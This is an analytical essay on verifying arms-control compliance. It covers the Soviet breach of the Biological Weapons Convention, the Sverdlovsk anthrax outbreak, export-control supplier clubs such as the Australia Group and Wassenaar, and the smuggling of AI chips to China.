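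AI companies already have trouble judging purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. Paxton explains that the company inferred users' intentions from technical signs combined with clues such as their country, their institution's credibility and whether they had hidden their identity. In one case its model had supplied information because the research could also have had a legitimate purpose.

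Zakaria and Naik therefore want to replace lists of dangerous agents with a wider set of warning signs, such as unusual outbreaks, purchases and pressure on hospitals. They would also grade compliance on a scale, because some members fall short for lack of money or expertise. These warning signs could help governments decide where to look more closely. But most have innocent explanations, and a grade for good laws and safe laboratories would reveal little about a programme that a capable government was determined to hide.

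### An AI verification proposal and the talks of 2026

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted most verification proposals since 2001.

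The White House published no plan. In December, Thomas DiNanno, a State Department under secretary, spoke about the proposal at an event in Geneva. The Trench reports that he suggested using AI to help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He mentioned verification again only at the end, and did not connect it to AI.

Fluegel thinks members should treat the speech as a political opening, even though nobody expects AI to solve the verification problem by itself. Jean Pascal Zanders, who writes The Trench, is more sceptical, and the lack of any detailed proposal supports him. AI could search far more published research and trade data than human analysts can. But a government that wanted to cheat would keep its records out of that data, and AI can't give its operators access to a closed laboratory.

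The main negotiations are taking place in a Working Group that members set up in 2022. It covers seven topics, including verification, yearly reports and scientific advice. It decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025 and must report to a conference of all members in 2027.

At its ninth session, in August 2026, the Working Group made some progress on verification. Guthrie reports that by the end members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. Iran and Russia had objected to the overall direction at recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. Members also disagreed about what to verify. In February the United States had wanted to focus on the bans and the duty to destroy weapons, while others wanted to include the convention's promises of scientific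 cooperation. Members disagreed about export controls on biological materials too, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Unless the delegates agree on the whole report, the parts they have already accepted will not bind them. If they do agree, the 2027 conference is expected to create another working group to discuss what verification might involve.

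## How the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the day it took effect in March 1975. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Soviet program by far the largest biological weapons effort any nation has undertaken. Moscow did not admit to the program until April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

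### The decision to expand

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). By the late 1960s it had stagnated, and some officials in the defence ministry thought the country's growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Nixon's advisers were reaching a similar view of the American programme. But at the end of 1971, nine months after Soviet diplomats had dropped their objection to a separate biological treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention the following April.

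*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to some time between 1969 and 1971. It describes a top-secret order of 1971 that made modern biotechnology a military priority and created Biopreparat, an organisation to develop it.

Whichever date is right, the Soviet Union had decided to break the rule before it signed. Chayes and Chayes explain many treaty violations by unclear rules, a lack of means to comply or changed conditions, but none of these explains the Soviet case. Downs and colleagues argue that governments rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break. That doesn't fit well either, because Moscow could gain from a rule that it expected only others to keep.

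### Biopreparat and the people who knew

Biopreparat was civilian in name only and secretly answered to the 15th Directorate of the armed forces' General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so new laboratories and fermentation plants had an obvious innocent explanation.

The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were standby plants, for use if war with the United States seemed likely. Together they could start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The whole programme employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, according to a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons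 Program* (2012), the standard history. Biopreparat's staff would have been only part of that number.

Most people in the Soviet biological weapons programme knew little beyond their own work. Zilinskas writes that the programme was kept more secret than even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners at length about nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, and the two volumes they produced do not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

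A small group of senior scientists, officers of the 15th Directorate and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry kept the programme going. By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was also discussing it, under the heading "Special Problems". The proposal then was to destroy the stockpiled weapons and keep everything else, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

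Historians give different but compatible accounts of when Mikhail Gorbachev learned of the programme. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that he knew the country had an illegal programme while he was denying it to foreign leaders. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, considers Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent him a letter about the programme. The denials that Leitenberg describes came during the fourteen months or so after that letter. Zaikov's letter gave a selective history, so officials were misleading their own president as well as foreign governments.

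### Why Moscow cheated

The evidence on motives is much thinner than on the later cover-up. For the cover-up, Hoffman could use papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, had kept from the final years. But the records of the original decision are still secret, and Zilinskas notes that the scientists who later talked to historians had lacked the clearance to know how their leaders reached it. So historians have to reconstruct the decision largely from what those scientists heard from military colleagues.

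One explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating too. American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its program. The White House and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision.

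Leitenberg doubts that the deception mattered much, although the timing is suggestive. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, and his interviews with officials and senior scientists convinced him that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas gave it a narrower role, writing that false beliefs about American work "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Such beliefs could have influenced which weapons the programme made without being the reason it existed.

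Former weapons scientists recalled the KGB telling them that the Americans still had a biological weapons program. Some found these briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known this was false, but may not have told the officials who made the decisions. There is therefore good evidence that staff were told the Americans were cheating, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders believed it.

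There is better evidence that scientists and officers pushed for the programme because it served their own interests. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the Soviet Union was far behind. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas cannot confirm the quotation, and his account of Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee comes from a man who had only heard about it. But almost all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win support. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute has also publicly praised him for persuading the leadership, though he spoke of "biosecurity" instead of weapons.

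Ovchinnikov's ally in the General Staff was Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. Nobody with power over the programme had much reason to ask whether the country needed it.

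Of the explanations for the Soviet decision to break the convention, the low chance of getting caught has the least direct support. Zilinskas lists it among six factors, but he infers it from the circumstances and cites no record of anyone considering the risk of detection. It is still plausible, because the convention gave nobody a right to inspect and the programme stayed hidden for many years.

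A hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy, so it makes sense only for a government that might want to use it by surprise. Many of the scientists thought the likely target was China, whose army could have outnumbered Soviet troops along their 4,300-kilometre border. Leitenberg adds NATO forces in Europe as a possible target, and notes that Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. American officials had assumed in 1972 that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. They were thinking of a nuclear stand-off between superpowers, but Soviet generals were also planning for a land war in Asia.

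### From an outbreak to an admission

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Ural Mountains, according to the National Security Archive. The first public report abroad came six months later, when a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany wrote that an explosion at a military plant had killed as many as a thousand people (The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*). The newspaper was right that the anthrax came from a military plant, but it greatly overstated the death toll, and later accounts attribute the release to a failed filter rather than an explosion.

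Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was possible, since people can catch anthrax from infected livestock. But American agencies thought the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory. Time's *New report on germ research* pointed out that the reported symptoms looked more like the lung form of the disease than the intestinal form. The two governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s, and in January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention for the first time.

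Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, changed the argument when he defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the whole organisation. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but only someone who had worked inside could tell outsiders what the work was for, much as company insiders now can about AI.

Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal. In December 1989 they decided to keep blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat, although an internal memorandum hinted that the military site might have been responsible. In January 1990 the foreign ministry cautiously suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that the outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording a day later. Two party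 officials complained that the draft, which had gone to only 15 people, should never have circulated.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Over the next fourteen months, Western leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still read from a prepared text that said, "We have no biological weapons." The two Western governments did not make any of this public. President George H. W. Bush had not mentioned Pasechnik's account when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. At the time, he needed Gorbachev's cooperation over Germany.

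British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992 and promised to close it, but he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. More defectors came forward, and that September Britain and the United States said the work was still going on. The best known of the later defectors was Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme, according to Medical Discovery News' *Death on a Breeze*. His 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, revealed the programme's size to the public.

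In September 1992 Russia promised access to its military laboratories in a joint statement with Britain and the United States. Russian negotiators then prolonged the talks on how the visits would work, and the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programmes got visitors into the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where they could satisfy themselves that the staff had moved to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories remained closed.

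By then scientists had also settled the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued against germ weapons in 1969, led a team of Russians and Americans who spent two years interviewing survivors and studying public health records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before people fell ill, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

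The study proved that the laboratory had leaked anthrax and that the official story was false. It did not prove a breach on its own, because the convention allows work with anthrax for protective purposes. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported only that the study raised the possibility of illegal experiments. Pasechnik and Yeltsin had provided the other evidence needed to show a breach.

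| Date | What outsiders learned | Years after the treaty took effect (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | An émigré newspaper reported a deadly release of bacteria from a military plant in Sverdlovsk | 5 |
| January 1984 | The United States formally accused the Soviet Union | 9 |
| October 1989 | Pasechnik described the programme from inside | 15 |
| April 1992 | Yeltsin confirmed it | 17 |
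| November 1994 | Meselson's team traced the outbreak to the military site | 20 |

Russia officially admitted that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons program, but since Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, its position has been that Soviet research was only defensive.

### Other violations, known and alleged

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War, so when it ran a secret programme in the 1980s it broke a promise that was not yet fully binding. UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit the programme in 1995. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan that August, which soon forced Iraq to make a fuller admission, including that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

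South Africa became a full member of the convention in 1975, and its army started a chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The programme was far smaller than the Soviet one and mostly aimed at the apartheid government's opponents, but it used a similar disguise, with front companies that posed as private laboratories. The public learned most of the details in 1998, at hearings of the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

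In all three countries, full disclosure came only after a military defeat or the fall of a government. The convention may therefore have had more violators than the few that are known, because a competent programme in a stable state would probably have stayed hidden.

In its annual report, the US State Department (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the convention. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Its findings on China and Iran are weaker. It is concerned about Chinese military research on toxins and cannot tell whether China ever got rid of an earlier programme. It suspects that Iran wants to keep the option of making germ weapons, but has difficulty separating Iran's permitted work from prohibited work.

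The public evidence that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme consists mainly of its secrecy and its renovation of a former weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. A government with a purely defensive programme might also renovate its laboratories and keep outsiders away from them. The State Department may have better classified evidence, but other countries have to take that on trust, and many remember that the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

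In June 2026 Aleksei Rtishchev, the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops, said that documents released by the United States proved Ukraine had broken the convention, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026). Moscow's record is a reason to doubt this claim. Leitenberg found that the Soviet Union spent decades, starting in 1949, accusing the United States of using biological weapons, and that every accusation was fabricated.

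A death in Siberia in the autumn of 2026 showed how little outsiders can still find out. A worker at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk fell ill and died, and the authorities did not disclose the circumstances. Russia told the World Health Organization (WHO) that there were no plague cases (The National, *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases*, 2026). The WHO pressed Russia to be more open (Chernova, Ullah et al., *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency*, 2026), and the United States sent a formal protest (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026). Nothing about the death suggests a breach of the convention, since anti-plague institutes have good reasons to handle plague, but Russia had no inspectors to call on if it wanted to convince others of this.

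### Would inspectors have caught it?

The programme's size is one reason to think inspections would have exposed it. Dozens of sites are hard to disguise completely, and the standby plants had far more capacity than any civilian product needed. What the experts saw when they visited in January 1991 made them more suspicious, even though their hosts were trying to mislead them. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research centre, argues that the lack of verification weakens both detection and deterrence.

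Sverdlovsk is the best example of what a right to investigate might have achieved. Meselson's team needed to know only where the victims had been and which way the wind had blown, and could find out both without entering the laboratory. They could have done so in the summer of 1979 if the Soviet Union had let them into the city. An automatic right to investigate unusual outbreaks could have exposed the Soviet story that tainted meat caused the outbreak as false within months.

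Repeated visits would also have raised the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors had made five visits a year from 1975 until Pasechnik defected, or about 70 in all, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing clear evidence. The chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per visit, it falls to about 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the visits are independent. A cover story that fooled one team would probably have fooled the next, so the true chance would have been lower.

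Sceptics can cite the same visits of January 1991. The experts knew from Pasechnik's account where to go and what to ask, yet they came home with suspicions and no proof. Inspectors in 1976 would have had no such account. They would have seen laboratories working on dangerous diseases and half-idle fermentation plants, and heard a civilian explanation for each. The military sites would probably have been left off the inspection list or prepared for the visit.

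A visit can also fail to reassure even when there is nothing to find. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. He complained that the visit had been superficial, and his government kept telling its scientists that the Americans were cheating.

An inspector's report would have gone to the same governments that already had evidence of the programme, and they might have done no more with it. The formal accusation of 1984 did not stop the programme. After Pasechnik defected, London and Washington had a detailed inside account but chose to protest privately, because they had more urgent business with Gorbachev. They never took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

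Inspectors would probably have raised serious suspicions some years before 1989 and forced the Soviet Union to hide more of the work in closed military sites, which might have kept the programme smaller. Supporters of inspections therefore seem right that they would have delayed the programme and made it more expensive. Sceptics seem right to doubt that inspections would have proved a violation, because inspectors would have been much less likely to find evidence that Moscow could not explain away.

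The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in 1972, so Britain and the United States had to choose between an unverified treaty with Moscow and no treaty with Moscow at all. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would almost certainly still have gone ahead, but Western governments would have had no agreed rule to accuse Moscow of breaking, and Yeltsin would have had no violation to admit.

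## Supplier clubs: export controls by informal agreement

A government that wants a forbidden weapon often has to buy some of the equipment abroad. Since 1949, groups of states that make such equipment have agreed among themselves not to sell it to buyers they distrust. The buyers promise nothing, and any seller can profit by taking an order that the others have turned down.

These supplier clubs are based on political understandings that are not legally binding, and nobody inspects their members. Some of their work supports treaties. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must not help others obtain biological weapons, and *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes one club's lists as practical guidance for meeting that duty.

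### From a shared list to a refused licence

Members first agree on a list of goods. Each government then writes the list into its own law, so a company must apply to that government for a licence to export a listed item. Officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and whether the buyer might pass the goods on. They approve most applications. A government that refuses one is supposed to notify the other members.

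Three of today's four clubs also have a "no-undercut" rule. Under it, a member must consult a partner before accepting an order that the partner has refused. The clubs decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to the list or keep out an applicant.

Suppose a trading company asks country A for a licence to send a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a pesticide factory. Officials suspect that the factory makes nerve agent, so they refuse and notify the Australia Group, the supplier club concerned with chemical and biological weapons. The company then orders the same vessel from a manufacturer in country B. Officials there find the notice, and the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require them to consult A before they license the sale. After hearing A's reasons, they will probably refuse too, but the guidelines leave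 the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

The company can still get around the rule by ordering through a front company with a new name, because the rule applies only if the buyer is the same. The rule also doesn't apply if A used a "catch-all" control, which lets a government stop unlisted goods if it is suspicious of their intended use. The company can also try country C, which is outside the group and never receives the notices.

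An example with invented numbers shows why refusal notices matter. Suppose five countries make the vessel, and officials in each have an even chance of spotting the danger. If they work independently and the company can try all five, its chance of getting a licence somewhere is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Even if officials spotted the danger 80 per cent of the time, the company's chance would still be 67 per cent. But if every member followed the first refusal, its chance would fall to 50 per cent, even with officials who spotted the danger only half the time.

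In practice, members reported refusals inconsistently. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group since 1996, 15 of them involving chemicals that could be used to make poison gas. The State Department replied that it had refused those licences for other reasons, but the group's secretariat thought it should have reported them anyway. Depending on the club, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had nothing to report. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, quietly discouraged companies from applying for licences they would not get, so their partners had no refusals to learn from.

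The missile club was also slow to share its refusals, which it circulated once a month on paper. The chair of one club told the auditors that a month gave a buyer more than enough time to find another seller.

Members had even less chance of noticing when a partner broke the no-undercut rule. The three clubs that had the rule did not collect information on approved sales, so nobody could compare approvals with earlier refusals. One State Department official said collecting it was unnecessary because the members were "self-policing". In the simple model, the chance of detection, p, depended mostly on intelligence agencies and probably on rival companies that wondered why they had lost an order.

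### Five clubs and their different rules

| Club | Founded | Members | Goods | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 (ended 1994) | 17 | Arms, nuclear and dual-use goods bound for communist states | Any member could block another's request for an exception |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 (40 in 2002) | Nuclear materials and equipment, related dual-use goods | No undercut; most buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear plants |
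| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU (33 members in 2002) | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | No undercut; members must have catch-all controls |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | 35 (33 in 2002) | Missiles, drones and their parts | No undercut; members almost always refuse to sell the largest systems |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 (33 in 2002) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Members report refusals but may sell what a partner has refused |

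Through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China. It had 17 members, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. A Japanese or French company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Moscow needed every member's consent, so Washington could stop the sale. The members accepted this because they agreed on who the enemy was, and they disbanded CoCom after the Soviet Union collapsed.

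Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and has no declared target. Under the arrangement's rules (1996), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse, but a member that approves essentially the same deal within three years must tell the others within 60 days. Wassenaar therefore allows undercutting but requires members to report it, while the other clubs discourage undercutting without keeping the records that would reveal it. GAO calculated that Wassenaar members reported only about 36 per cent of their refusals on time, although the secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete.

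Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to supply nuclear goods only to countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. Nobody verifies that the members keep this agreement, but it puts pressure on buyers to accept inspections.

### Missile programmes that stopped and others that continued

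According to GAO, State Department officials credited the MTCR with helping to end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. Outside experts thought it might also have slowed programmes in India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Buyers had to pay more, wait longer, build elaborate purchasing networks and settle for older technology.

The evidence on chemical weapons is vaguer. Experts told GAO that the Australia Group had cut off some sources of supply, and that some countries had stopped trying to acquire chemical weapons as a result. But GAO did not name the countries, and part of this account came from the group's own public statements.

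The officials who praised the clubs often ran the policy themselves. None of the governments GAO contacted had set criteria for judging whether the clubs worked, and its auditors warned that sanctions, treaties and diplomacy could have produced some of the same results.

The two lists of missile programmes differ in more than access to parts. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. Argentina and Brazil wanted better relations with the suppliers, and they accepted full nuclear inspections partly in return for peaceful nuclear cooperation. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea all had enemies they badly wanted to deter, and all five now have ballistic missiles in service. Refusing to sell parts may therefore have delayed determined governments and persuaded mainly those that wanted something else from the sellers to give up their programmes.

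A club can also influence sellers outside it. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the group's lists de facto international standards for controlling such exports.

China's missile exports are a harder test. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, and China promised to follow the MTCR's rules partly to get the sanctions lifted. GAO found that in 2002 China was still committed only to the original 1987 rules, which covered missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. The members had since extended them to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. So China could keep its promise and still sell things that members would have refused to sell.

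Western governments saw China as spreading sensitive technology until the early 2000s, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the other three clubs. Its applications stalled because members still had doubts about its exports, and China then lost interest, SIPRI reports. Since 2020 it has brought its control lists closer to the clubs' lists.

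China's partial adherence has clearly changed its laws, but the members' doubts suggest that it has changed Chinese sales less. Because China remains outside the missile club, its officials do not receive the members' refusal notices and could approve a sale in good faith without knowing that another government had already turned the buyer down.

### Milling machines for submarines, and fuel for India

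The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules took place in 1982 and 1983, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, which helps make submarines quieter. CoCom barred such sales, so the companies told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type they could legally export. Newspapers did not report the breach for about four years.

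The licensing officials had checked the paperwork, but it was false. Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for the trading company that helped arrange the deal, revealed the truth in a letter to CoCom's Paris office in December 1985. CoCom asked Japan to investigate, Toshiba Machine denied everything, and the Japanese trade ministry accepted the denial. The United States kept pressing the two governments, and the story became public in March 1987.

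Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all the group's products. The law Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred the US government from buying most products from their parent companies. By then Toshiba's chairman and president had resigned, and Japan had increased its penalties for illegal exports.

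How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed. Its submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them.

CoCom had no penalty for Toshiba's breach of its rules. The United States could punish the company because it sold so much there, and that power made cheating look less profitable to other exporters. The United States had much less leverage over Russia in the best-documented breach of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

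Russia wanted to sell fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. India had nuclear weapons and accepted inspections at Tarapur, but not at all its nuclear plants. In December 2000, 32 of the 34 members at a special meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group declared that the sale would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia claimed a safety exemption and shipped the fuel the next month. The United States and several other governments protested, but this did not affect the delivery.

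Inspectors would have revealed nothing new about the Tarapur sale, since everyone knew about it in advance. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule requiring full inspections. The United States had urged the exemption because it now wanted nuclear trade with India too.

Members can sometimes object to a sale before it goes through. The United States protested to 11 other members about their proposed exports at least 34 times between 1998 and 2002, according to GAO. GAO does not record how many of those sales the members dropped, so the protests may have prevented several breaches or very few.

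### New sellers, rival exporters and Russia's veto

Clubs lose control when their former customers learn to make the goods themselves. By 2002 North Korea was selling missile parts and expertise to several countries, including Iran. A US intelligence report warned that India, Pakistan and Iran could become suppliers too. A 2004 follow-up audit by GAO found the same problem with cruise missiles and drones. The clubs had widened their lists, but key countries were not members.

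India has since joined three of the clubs, which brought a potential outside seller under their rules. But every new member gets a veto and may disagree with the others about which buyers are dangerous.

Commercial pressure can also lead members to loosen a rule. At the start of 2002, Wassenaar required a licence to export computers faster than 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. That January the United States announced that American companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 million to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence. Several members accused it of acting alone. Eight months later the club raised its limit to 190,000 million. Computers were improving so fast that the old limit may have made little sense, but a member that kept to it in the meantime would have lost sales to American companies.

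Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created a different problem, because Russia belongs to the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar, and has used its veto to keep new items off their lists. The Australia Group, the only one of the four without Russia, adopted a statement strongly condemning Russia's actions, as SIPRI recorded that year.

Russia's vetoes do not breach the rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, although *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists them as its example of non-compliance with the arrangement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a more serious complaint, that Russia has tended to use exchanges of information to gather intelligence. The arrangement relies on members telling each other which sales they have refused, so if this is true, they are now also informing a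 hostile government.

The other members cannot remove Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's vote, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Starting a new group without Russia would also be difficult, because many countries have built Wassenaar's lists into their laws.

Like-minded governments have copied each other's controls. During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and others restricted exports of technologies such as quantum computers, advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them. That September the United States began letting companies export certain technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for the exemption on at least some of the 24 technologies covered. This gives other governments a reason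 to adopt equivalent controls, since their companies get easier access to American goods.

The parallel system has since grown. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 more states, and the European Union, adopted controls on items that Russia had blocked. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the EU's list, subject to a two-month review (*EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

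Wassenaar still does some routine work. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated the control list entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment. Members also discuss new technologies at Wassenaar before adopting controls at home, so the club can help prepare rules that it cannot pass itself.

The United States, like Russia, has weakened the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, and SIPRI criticises Washington for using export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China.

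### AI chips as a supplier arrangement

Controls on AI chips resemble CoCom's more than Wassenaar's, because they aim mainly at one country. Since 2018 the United States has imposed widening restrictions on semiconductor sales to China, to slow China's military progress and preserve the American lead. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, have restricted exports of some of it. Few companies can produce the most advanced chips or the machines that make them, so supply should be easier to control than it was for missile parts.

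But this group has no founding text and no equivalent of CoCom's veto. If partners don't adopt matching rules, the United States can claim authority over foreign products made with American technology, which has caused friction with its allies. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would have Washington work with partners to apply US restrictions to their exports of chipmaking machines. SIPRI notes that American observers expect this to fail unless Washington returns to serious negotiation.

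Smugglers have got some chips past the controls. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four US federal cases in which prosecutors traced chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars through shell companies and false paperwork. The method is much like Toshiba Machine's, since in both cases the seller's government sees acceptable paperwork while the goods go somewhere else. Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute. Blacklisted Chinese universities have also obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records cited in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

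The number of chips smuggled into China was still unknown as of early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators find, so more prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. Anyone who tried to check an AI agreement by tracking chips would face the same uncertainty.

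Sellers do part of the policing, but they profit from every sale and so have an obvious reason not to check their customers too closely. US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). In November, fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in a letter to investigate whether the company had kept supplying customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The letter does not establish that it did.

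Some chips reach China legally. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. If that account is right, the failure was in licensing, and better border checks would not have prevented it.

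Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing time in another country's data centres. On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it says pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion", as *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports. The rule gives officials a say over which data centres get new chips, but they can't tell from an export licence who later rents them.

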